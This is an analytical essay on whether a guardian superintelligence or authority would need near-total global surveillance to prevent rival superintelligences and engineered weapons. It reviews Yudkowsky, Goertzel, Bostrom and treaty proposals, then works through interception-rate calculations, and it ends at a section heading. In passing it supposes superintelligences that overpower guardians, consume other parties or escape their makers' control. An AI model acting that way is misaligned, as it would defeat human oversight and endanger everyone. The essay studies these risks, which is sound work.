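# Global surveillance as a condition for preventing rival superintelligences and weapons of mass destruction

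## The argument that a guardian must watch almost everything

Several writers on catastrophic risk have described a kind of guardian, which is either a superintelligence or an authority that has one. A superintelligence is an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The guardian's job is to prevent a short list of catastrophes and otherwise leave people alone. The two main ones are that a small group or even a single person uses a weapon of mass destruction, such as an engineered disease, and that somebody builds a rival superintelligence outside the guardian's control, which could overpower the guardian or devastate the world.

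A guardian cannot stop a project it does not know about, and a project to build a rival superintelligence or a weapon of mass destruction might begin in an ordinary building with a small staff. This suggests that a guardian would have to watch nearly everything, including chips, laboratories, communications, and perhaps research itself.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an early version, the Sysop Scenario, in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). In this scenario, a friendly superintelligence runs the solar system much as an operating system runs a computer, and does whatever the inhabitants ask unless the request would violate someone else's rights. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a mildly superhuman AI that would hold back dangerous technologies while humanity worked out what it wanted from more powerful AI. It would be connected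 to worldwide surveillance systems and command a large force of robots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if some invention makes mass destruction easy, civilization will have no general protection without far more thorough policing and far stronger global governance. In Bostrom's version, states do the watching with cameras, networks and fairly ordinary AI software, so the argument does not depend on a superintelligent guardian.

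*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, describes a "Gatekeeper" future in which a superintelligence interferes only as much as necessary to prevent the creation of another. In its "1984" future, a human-led surveillance state permanently prevents superintelligence by banning certain kinds of AI research. The Sysop and the AI Nanny both do more than the gatekeeper, which is close to a pure guardian. Goertzel's Nanny would also help abolish disease and scarcity, and would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, though a later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, leaves open the option of holding superintelligence off forever.

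Yudkowsky stressed that a powerful guardian need not meddle. Someone who hated interference could do as he liked with any matter he controlled until he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house. The Sysop would then refuse, as a computer refuses an illegal operation. But it could refuse only if it already knew what the matter was turning into, so a guardian that intervenes very rarely may still have to observe a great deal.

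### Prevention instead of punishment

Most criminal law is enforced after the crime. Police investigate a murder once it has happened, and the prospect of prison deters some would-be killers. Well-run states survive the murders that still occur. Enforcement after the fact can also work against harm that builds up slowly. In Bostrom's example of a much worse global warming, officials could hold polluters to account later, because emissions take time to reach dangerous levels and it would be tolerable if a few polluters escaped.

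Punishment after the fact is not an adequate fallback against a pathogen that kills billions. It cannot bring back the dead, there may be no court left to impose it, and the threat of it means little to an attacker who expects to die anyway. A rival superintelligence is an even harder case, because if it can overpower the guardian, nobody can punish it once it is running.

A guardian's work is preventive policing, which means stopping a forbidden act while somebody is still preparing it. Unlike a detective, who works back from a crime to a suspect, the guardian must pick out the preparations from all the innocent activity that resembles them. For any such case, Bostrom asks how long the technology takes to deploy, how observable the steps are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from behavior nobody wants to forbid. A watcher has many chances to detect a weapon that takes years and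 a large factory to make, but almost none to detect one that takes an afternoon in a kitchen.

Goertzel considers the objection that the Nanny might not be able to recognize and stop a technology smarter than itself. He answers that the Nanny would be much smarter than the people building the technology, and compares it to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. This answer also depends on timing, because the Nanny must intervene before the project succeeds.

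### The premises

None of these writers lays the argument out in exactly the following steps, but most of what they say fits into them.

1. Some reachable technology lets a few people, or one project, devastate or take over the world.
2. Someone would use it, and threats would not deter everyone.
3. One success may be irreversible, so a guardian must stop nearly every attempt in time.
4. A guardian that watched more narrowly would miss some attempts.
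5. No other measure does the job.

Therefore a guardian needs near-total monitoring: monitoring that covers almost every place, person or machine where somebody could prepare a forbidden project.

That conclusion concerns what the job requires. Whether anyone should build such a guardian is a separate matter, and it needs a further premise:

6. The protection outweighs the danger of the system itself.

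Goertzel's argument comes nearest to this form. It has five premises: (1) halting the advance of technology is not feasible; (2) as technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources; (3) humans grow less and less able to monitor what is being developed; (4) an AI Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably turn out well; and (5) a permanent or very long halt to new technology would be undesirable. He regards the first four as likely but uncertain empirical claims, and the fifth as a value judgment. The third premise is his reason for wanting a machine to do the watching.

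**Premise 1** covers two different dangers, weapons and AI. For weapons, its most general form is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some reachable level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. For AI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) state the premise well in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think humanity could probably survive the wars, economic shocks and misuse that powerful AI might bring, but they do not think it would recover from AI systems capable of permanently disempowering it. They propose a halt that states enforce and verify together, with no superintelligent guardian, but their proposal relies on much the same premises. Someone could accept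 premise 1 for engineered diseases and reject it for AI, or the reverse, and would then want very different things watched.

The argument also depends on the word "reachable", because a terrible device that is physically possible but that nobody would ever find is no reason to watch anyone.

In support of **premise 2**, Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. That would be more than eight thousand people in a world of about eight billion. He has in mind motives such as ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. The premise requires only that some of these people have the means to destroy civilization.

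People could build a rival superintelligence without malice. They might want money or security, or believe that a less careful competitor will otherwise build it first. Scher and colleagues describe the leading AI companies as stuck in a collective action problem of this kind. Threats would certainly deter many of these builders. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that criminalizing such research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even a reduction that large would leave some of the research going on.

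Yudkowsky's argument for the Sysop illustrates **premise 3**. He imagines a world without a Sysop, where each new superintelligence rules its own territory as it sees fit. Most are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Eventually one is an aggressor, and it consumes everyone in the solar system who isn't already protected by another superintelligence. He compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. The argument holds even if any one superintelligence is unlikely to be an aggressor, because new ones keep appearing and a single aggressor is enough to cause the catastrophe.

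The premise includes the word "may" because not every danger on the list could cause a general disaster through a single attack. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a single attacker can destroy a city but not a civilization, and the general disaster takes hundreds of separate attacks. "Nearly every attempt" is therefore a looser standard there than it is for a pathogen whose single release could kill billions.

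Surveillance can be too narrow in where it looks or in what it looks for, and **premise 4** covers both. On geography, Bostrom says that if one malicious use could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the machinery of control, including a state that declined it because its citizens have a constitutional right to privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

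Watchers who track only large objects will miss small ones. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". He adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project that wants to push the frontier has to test at scale, where it is easier to detect. Premise 4 is therefore stronger for the early research than for the finished system.

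The argument for **Premise 5** is that the alternatives to surveillance fall short, and most of it comes from Bostrom. Secrecy fails when other people rediscover the secret, and restricting materials fails when the ingredients are already widely available. Deterrence doesn't stop the apocalyptic residual, and risk assessment helps only if somebody acts on it. Stopping all technological development is hardly realistic, and he thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. Changing human motives would have to reach almost everyone. He concludes that none of these is a *general* solution, though he recommends several of them against particular dangers. He also thinks surveillance is not enough by itself, because a government that can see everything its citizens do may still have strong reasons to attack another government. For that problem he looks to global governance. Goertzel rules out a different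 alternative, building a superintelligence with reliably good goals and letting it take over from the start, on the grounds that nobody has any idea how to do it.

The same writers differ on **premise 6**. Bostrom does not judge the overall balance, and warns that his silence about the objections does not mean he finds them weak. Goertzel, who dislikes bosses and bureaucracies, accepts the premise reluctantly and regards the Nanny, like government, as offensive but necessary. Yudkowsky favored the Sysop only for its expected consequences, and would lose his reason for wanting one if someone showed that the aggressor problem did not exist or that a Sysop would not help with it. Scher and colleagues concede that their own treaty would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. One can consistently accept premises 1 to 5 and reject the sixth,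 on the view that a world with near-total monitoring is more dangerous than the catastrophes it would prevent.

### What a guardian could watch, and how widely

"Near-total monitoring" is vague until someone specifies what is monitored. There are four broad targets, ordered here from least to most intrusive to monitor.

The least intrusive approach is to monitor materials and machines. Scher and colleagues propose that authorities track AI chips from the factory onward and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That much hardware was worth about $500,000 in 2025, and few people own it.

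Watching places means sending inspectors onto somebody's premises, where they also see things they did not come to inspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has yet used this right to demand an inspection.

Watching people for signs of a forbidden project also captures much else in their lives. One of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalog is monitoring software on AI researchers' work devices, overseen by outside inspectors. Nearly everything such software records in a day has nothing to do with a forbidden project.

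Ideas are the most intrusive thing to monitor, because they need no equipment and people share them through the same channels as all their other thoughts. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 classifies all information about the design of nuclear weapons until officials declassify it, even if a physicist works out the design alone.

Each target can also be monitored to different degrees. Targeted monitoring covers particular suspects, sites or jobs, like the background checks that Bostrom recommends for staff in certain biology laboratories. Comprehensive monitoring covers every member of a defined class. For example, the chip rule applies to every large cluster in the world but not to small ones. Near-total monitoring covers almost everything, and Bostrom illustrates it with a tag with cameras and microphones that everybody wears around their neck.

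What a guardian watches and how closely it watches can vary separately. It might track nearly all AI chips without reading any private letters. Whether that would be enough depends on how much equipment a forbidden project needs. The less it needs, the more the guardian has to watch people and ideas rather than machines. Even then, it might not have to watch everyone. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, so a guardian could watch all of them closely and leave the other eight billion people alone. That would work only while humans do most of the research. AI systems that can do the research instead are very easy to copy and, as Scher points out, considerably harder to find.

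## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the objections to it

The idea that a technology within reach could let a few people cause devastation, and that someone would use it (premises 1 and 2), is older than the current debate. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords about the atomic bomb as an early version. Bostrom was the first to define the idea carefully, in 2019, and most later writers are arguing with his version.

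Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has pulled out a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent.

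### The definition

The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. As Bostrom words it, if "technological development continues", people will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi ...".

The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

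1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. There is no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
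3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual, the would-be destroyers of civilization.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Today 15 percent would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 flu. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

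He deliberately sets this bar well below extinction. He wants to know when keeping the present order would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and a disaster that most people survive could be enough. Someone can therefore accept the hypothesis without believing that any technology will kill everyone.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis gives people a "pro tanto reason" to favor stronger surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning a real reason that other considerations may outweigh. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who gives it a 10 percent chance therefore has about a tenth as much reason to want surveillance as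 someone who is certain of it, and could easily decide that the risk of tyranny matters more.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration of a black ball is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

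Szilard sees at once that he has to keep this secret. Few other physicists will agree not to publish if he won't tell them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Physics will keep advancing anyway, and before long an inventive student could work it out.

He then persuades Albert Einstein, and together they warn President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. The government considers banning nuclear physics outside its own laboratories, which it could hardly justify in public without giving the secret away. If it manages to impose the ban anyway, the physicists it has put out of work speculate about the reason. Some guess correctly, and sooner or later one of them talks. Even if no American does, scientists abroad make the same discovery.

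The only remaining option is to control the materials. Metal is too important to give up, so governments ban glass and seize batteries, probably only after a few cities have been destroyed. But shards of glass are still everywhere and some people have hidden batteries, so extortionists, nihilists and people who are simply curious destroy many more cities. The survivors abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under a regime of paid informants, police raids, continuous monitoring and summary executions.

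Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. If civilization later recovers, the danger returns, because people remember the method or rediscover it.

The story is persuasive about how badly things would go, but it is not evidence that any such technology exists. It does show that nobody chose to make nuclear weapons hard to build. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. The difficulty of getting nuclear material, rather than the cost of energy, has protected the world.

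### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what brings the disaster about.

Easy nukes are Bostrom's example of **type 1**, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that such a world would quite count as vulnerable. If the same five people could instead make a disease in that time that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

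In **type 2a**, powerful actors have both the ability and the incentive to devastate civilization. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, each superpower could be fairly sure of hitting back after a nuclear attack, partly because its submarines were hard to find, which made striking first unattractive. Bostrom imagines a history in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first would then have come through relatively unharmed, and because each side would have known that the other knew this too, ordinary fear might have been enough to start a war.

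**Type 2b** also involves bad incentives, but here a great many actors each do a little damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and ordinary driving and farming heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius.

**Type 0** is an accident in which well-meaning people go ahead with a technology because they have misjudged its hidden risk. Perfect coordination would not have changed their decision. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter. He considers the chance of this negligible, but notes that experts do get such calculations wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes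 in the bomb would not contribute. About a decade earlier, Manhattan Project scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

### Where the race to superintelligence belongs

In a note to his paper, Bostrom classifies the race to superintelligence as a type 2a vulnerability, not as a reason to watch everyone in case somebody builds a dangerous AI. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a competitor who will take greater risks. A developer in that position has ordinary motives and doesn't belong to the apocalyptic residual. Nielsen also treats superintelligence as a collective action problem, in which everyone would have to forgo something that serves their own interest but might devastate everybody else.

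Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance does much to reduce type 2a vulnerabilities, because it doesn't change governments' own incentives. He thinks stronger social control may even have made past wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on states that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively. Better surveillance might help indirectly, for instance by making arms treaties easier to verify. But he finds it equally plausible that, without a reliable way to settle international disputes, better surveillance would on balance create or worsen these vulnerabilities.

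Bostrom recommends global governance for type 2a. In the nuclear case, a world authority would order all the weapons dismantled and send in inspectors with whatever powers they needed to make sure nobody rebuilt them. For AI, the equivalent would be to inspect states, companies and data centers. This could be very intrusive for the people who work there, but it would not require watching the general public. Universal surveillance of individuals follows from type 1, where the danger could come from anyone.

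So a lot depends on when AI would move from type 2a to type 1. Bostrom doesn't say, but his definitions suggest that AI stays in type 2a as long as only states and very large companies can build a system that could devastate the world. It would become type 1 once small groups could build one too, and there were enough destructive people among them to make devastation extremely likely. He expects some black balls to follow this path, requiring specialists and special equipment for several years before the average person can use them.

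With AI, the change could come gradually, as better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of building a dangerous system, or suddenly, if somebody stole or published a finished system that a small group could run. Even then, a newcomer with a few computers may be unable to defeat a guardian with millions, unless the newcomer's AI can design a weapon, such as a disease, that the guardian cannot defend against.

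Cheap superintelligence also wouldn't fit type 1 neatly. Hardly anybody wants to blow up a city, but many people would want a superintelligence, for money or out of curiosity. If such systems tend to escape their makers' control, then the dangerous group is everyone who can afford to try, and one in a million is far too low an estimate of its size. But threats work much better on people with ordinary motives than on the apocalyptic residual. The amount of surveillance needed would therefore depend on how far easier deterrence offsets the larger number of builders.

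AI could also turn out to be type 0. Developers under no pressure might study a system for years, agree that it was safe, and be wrong. Surveillance would not prevent this, because nobody would consider the project forbidden. A guardian built by careful people who had misjudged it would be a disaster of this kind.

### How many people would do it?

Premise 2 depends heavily on the apocalyptic residual, whose size Bostrom estimates without a survey or count. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that Bostrom groups very different people together. Some terrorists want mass destruction as a means to a further goal, and governments can sometimes negotiate with them. Members of a world-ending cult want destruction for its own sake, so there is nothing to negotiate about, but they are far fewer, and Brewer expects them to be less well connected and less competent.

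A would-be destroyer also needs the knowledge and the means to be dangerous. If only one person in 10,000 has the skill and equipment that the weapon requires, and skill is unrelated to motive, then the expected number of capable people among Bostrom's 8,000 or so would-be destroyers is less than one.

Brewer's other argument is from experience. It already seems fairly feasible to cause a catastrophe, and some people would like to, yet it keeps not happening. So at least one of three things must be true: causing a catastrophe is harder than it looks, the people who want one are less capable than we imagine, or present efforts to stop them work better than we think.

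The third possibility does little to support the case against surveillance, because some of those present efforts are surveillance. The argument also draws on a period in which every weapon of mass destruction was hard to make, so it is weak evidence about one that is easy to make. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and would probably have used them. Both groups were organized and had money, so people who want such weapons are not always incompetent. And if nuclear weapons were easy to make, several hundred people who each wanted to destroy one city would be enough to end civilization, even if none of them wanted to end it.

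Brewer's objection seems strongest for weapons that take rare skill and do limited damage each time. It is weak for a weapon that anyone could use. It is also weak for a disease that kills billions after one release, because a single competent group could release it.

### Would repression create more destroyers?

The size of the apocalyptic residual may depend on how governments behave. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a young astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance brings creeping totalitarianism, which makes more people want to destroy civilization,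 which seems to call for more surveillance.

Ćirković does not accuse Bostrom of wanting this. He thinks that Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, misunderstand Bostrom, and that Bostrom's measures would become more severe only in proportion to the threat. Ćirković presents his own suggestions, which include limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing people, as additions to Bostrom's.

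His evidence is thin. He cites scholars who describe a morbid streak in totalitarian ideologies, but he has no data on how would-be mass murderers became that way. In the novel, the heroine's main ally is an American billionaire who was never repressed and came to hate humanity through radical environmentalism. Still, the mechanism is believable, and anyone proposing near-total monitoring should want to know how strong it is.

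Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from type 1 technologies by only about 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would require. It might be one, a hundred, or several thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If there are 8,000 potential attackers, cutting them to 4,000 helps only if the number required lies between 4,000 and 8,000, which on his assumption covers about 8 percent of the dangerous cases.

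By the same calculation, if repression doubled the residual to 16,000, the risk would rise by only about 8 percent. So on Bostrom's assumptions, neither Ćirković's remedy nor the effect he warns about would change the risk very much. But the calculation leaves out the guardian. A guardian has to stop attackers one by one, so every additional attacker is another chance to miss one.

### Does technology have to keep advancing?

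The hypothesis applies only if technological development continues, and Brewer doubts that we must assume it will. Cremer and Kemp (2024) more broadly criticize the dominant approach to studying existential risk for an apparent commitment to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops more or less regardless of what people decide. Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development, but he isn't a strong determinist. He says that even if every possible technology will be invented eventually, people can influence which ones come first, and he wants them to delay the dangerous ones.

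Ćirković finds the semi-anarchic condition ambiguous. Bostrom mostly treats invention as a random process, and all three features of the condition concern what happens after a dangerous technology exists. Ćirković would rather identify dangerous technologies before they are invented. He proposes that researchers map possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, to show which inventions depend on which others and which are dangerous. Without such a map, he suggests, we are like a driver who looks at the thousands of parts in a broken-down car and concludes that repair is hopeless. A good mechanic doesn't have a complete description of every part either, but knows roughly what they do and which ones tend to fail. Ćirković grants that mapping technology would be extremely complex, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls it impossible.

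A map like this would probably work best for technologies that are nearly within reach. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok notes that if a nuclear war ever kills billions of people, quantum mechanics will turn out to have been a black ball, though nobody could have predicted that when physicists were developing it.

A good map would also be dangerous to publish. Nielsen compares some technologies to the demons in folk stories that appear when somebody speaks their true name. He thinks early warnings about AI inspired several of the people who later founded the leading AI companies. Ćirković leaves open who should draw the map and who should be allowed to read it. If both are limited to a small group working in secret, his alternative to surveillance would itself need a good deal of secrecy and control.

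### Vulnerable or friendly

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. The two hypotheses could both be true, because Bostrom's threshold for harm is far lower than the end of civilization, and Nielsen thinks of them as regions on a continuum. He held the friendly view for most of his life but now doubts it. He says many technology enthusiasts simply assume it and decline to discuss the matter.

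One argument for a friendly world is that if matter could easily be made to destroy us, this would have happened by chance at some point in the Earth's history. Nielsen thinks this is reasonable up to a point. But matter can take so many forms that only a tiny fraction of them have arisen by chance in billions of years, and somebody who understands the physics does not search at random.

Nielsen gives the example of a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fires don't normally burn there, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and anyone who learned enough chemistry to light the sand could start a fire that consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly. He argues that such a world would seem perfectly safe until its scientists were quite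 advanced.

There is no good way to test whether the world is vulnerable. Inventing a cheap doomsday technology would prove that one exists, but not that civilization had been almost certain to find it. People therefore have to rely on judgment, which Nielsen observes varies with their training. Unlike most economists, physicists and security experts have seen simple rules produce shocking surprises.

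Whether a technology is a black ball may also depend on the defences it meets. A germ's ability to cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, and fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. Tabarrok uses this to argue for faster progress. He assumes that every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, such as a cheap vaccine against an engineered disease. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes before the black ball only half the time. If they draw several at once, the two will sometimes arrive together. With ten balls drawn five at a time, the antidote comes before or with the black ball about 72 percent of the time. He concludes that broad, fast research can lower the risk, and that speed also shortens the dangerous period when an antidote comes late.

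The model is less reassuring when there are several black balls. If there are ten, each with its own antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the chance that every antidote is drawn before its black ball is about one in a thousand. Drawing larger handfuls improves the odds, but the odds remain poor unless each handful is a large part of the urn. Bostrom also allows that some dangers may have no antidote, and suspects that nuclear weapons are one of them. Even when an antidote has been invented, it still has to be distributed. A vaccine must reach billions of people before it protects them from a disease that an attacker has to release only once.

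## How reliable prevention would have to be

Premise 3 is that a guardian must stop nearly every attempt in time, because one success may be irreversible. The share it must stop depends on how many attempts people make and how many successful ones civilization can survive.

Suppose people make N attempts, and the guardian stops each one independently with probability q. I call q the interception rate, meaning the share of real attempts that monitoring catches in time. The expected number of successes is N(1 − q). The chance that no attempt succeeds is q^N, which is very close to exp(−N(1 − q)) when q is near 1. With 100 attempts and an interception rate of 99 percent, the expected number of successes is one, and the chance of none is about 37 percent.

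### One success or hundreds

Bostrom's figure of one undeterrable person in a million gives about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them made one attempt and the guardian intercepted 99.9 percent, about eight attempts would succeed, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 1 in 3,000. That rate offers almost no protection if one success is enough for disaster, as with a disease that kills billions after a single release. Reducing the expected number of successes to 0.1 would require intercepting more than 99.998 percent of attempts, or missing no more than one in 80,000, and would still leave a nearly 10 percent chance of disaster.

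If anyone could make nuclear weapons, prevention could be much less reliable, because devastating civilization would take hundreds of separate attacks. Suppose, again as an illustration, that it takes 300 destroyed cities. With an interception rate of 97 percent, attackers would destroy about 240, and the chance of their reaching 300 would be roughly one in ten thousand. Civilization would probably survive, but the attacks would be by far the worst catastrophe in its history, so a rate high enough to keep civilization from being devastated may still be much too low to accept.

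The number of attempts matters as much as the interception rate. If the weapon required such rare skill that the expected number of attempts fell from 8,000 to 0.8, an interception rate of 87.5 percent would be enough to keep expected successes at 0.1.

The longer the guardian has to prevent attacks, the more reliable it must be, because new would-be destroyers keep appearing. If it allowed 0.1 expected successes every year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be about 1 in 22,000. To keep the risk near 10 percent for the whole century, it would have to miss attempts a hundred times less often.

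Good intentions don't remove the problem. Bostrom notes that when many people can each take some action alone, the chance that somebody takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. This is true even if they all share the same goals, because some of them will misjudge the consequences. He calls this the unilateralist's curse. It applies to a rival superintelligence, whose builders may sincerely think it safe. If 1,000 groups could build one and each had a 1 percent chance of deciding to go ahead, about ten would try. If the work took so much money and hardware that only 20 groups ever tried, an interception rate of 99.5 percent would keep expected successes at 0.1. (All these figures are invented.)

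### Checks that fail together

A miss rate of one in 80,000 is easier to reach when a project takes months, because the guardian has many chances to notice it. If an attempt has to pass ten independent checks, each check needs to catch only about 68 percent of attempts for the whole system to reach that rate.

Real checks are rarely independent. If there is a 1 percent chance that attackers are using a method that none of the ten checks can detect, adding more checks of a similar kind cannot raise the interception rate above 99 percent. Failures would also cluster, because attackers would copy methods they heard had worked.

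For the same reason, the interception rate can differ greatly from the share of the world that the guardian watches. Monitoring 99 percent of laboratories stops far fewer than 99 percent of attempts if attackers move to the other 1 percent. But if every attempt needs the same rare ingredient, a guardian that tracks it might stop almost all attempts while watching very little. So even if premise 3 is true, it doesn't by itself show that the guardian must watch nearly everything.

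It would also be hard to confirm that a system was this reliable. As a rule of thumb, if a system passes all n of its tests, one can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Confirming a miss rate below one in 80,000 would therefore take about 240,000 realistic tests without a miss.

Actual tests have been far smaller. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes how the US National Security Agency tested Skynet, a program for identifying terrorists from phone records. The agency had data on seven known terrorists and 100,000 random phone users. It trained the program on six of the terrorists, then tested whether it could find the seventh among the random users. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group objected that seven cases are too few to train and test a model, and that the result means nothing if the agency used the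 same records for both. Even a program that found all seven terrorists in fair tests could miss around a third of terrorists in wider use.

A guardian could stage mock attempts to get more data. But *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, points out that simulated data rest on assumptions about how terrorists behave and cannot show that a method works in the real world.

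### When nobody knows how many successes it takes

For a weapon that nobody has invented yet, Bostrom treats each order of magnitude for the number of attackers required as about equally likely, which statisticians call a log-uniform distribution. In his example, a new technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people may be about equally likely to let that person kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone.

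His estimate that halving the number of would-be destroyers cuts the risk by only 5 to 10 percent follows from this. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. If the number of successes required is spread evenly over k orders of magnitude, halving the number of would-be destroyers therefore prevents disaster in only 0.3/k of cases, which is 10 percent if k is 3 and 5 percent if k is 6.

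The same calculation applies to surveillance. Expected successes are N(1 − q), so halving the share of attempts that the guardian misses has the same effect as halving the number of attackers. A surveillance system that only halved misses would therefore also reduce the risk by 5 to 10 percent. Each tenfold cut in misses reduces the risk by about 1/k. Surveillance might cut misses by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, while nobody knows how to shrink the apocalyptic residual that much.

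The table below illustrates this for 8,000 attempts. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is 1.2 billion deaths. Attackers would need 1,200, 120, 12, two or one successes to reach it, depending on which of his five possibilities is true. The table's last column gives the five possibilities equal weight.

| Interception rate | Expected successes | Risk if one success is enough | Risk if it takes 300 | Risk if the number is unknown |
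|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 800 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 80% |
| 99% | 80 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 8 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 42% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 55% | nearly 0% | 15% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 8% | nearly 0% | 2% |

The risk from any particular weapon drops steeply once the interception rate is high enough. When nobody knows which weapon is coming, the risk falls gradually, with no sudden change as the guardian approaches total coverage. A guardian that stops 99 percent of attempts prevents devastation in two of the five cases, even though it misses 80 attempts.

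Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a claim about unknown dangers in general, since even a fairly unreliable system would give real protection. But this doesn't show that such a system is good enough. Each tenfold improvement is worth roughly as much as the one before, so anyone who wants to stop at 99 percent has to argue that the downsides of going further outweigh the added protection. Those downsides probably grow with each step, because the guardian would start with the most obvious places and move on to more private ones.

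The gradual decline also reflects our ignorance, and would disappear if we knew more. For example, if somebody publishes a recipe for a disease that needs only one release, the column for a single success applies, and the 99 percent system is nearly useless. The log-uniform assumption is also a guess. If weapons that kill billions are much rarer than weapons that kill millions, the early improvements are worth more and the last ones less.

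### False alarms and the base rate

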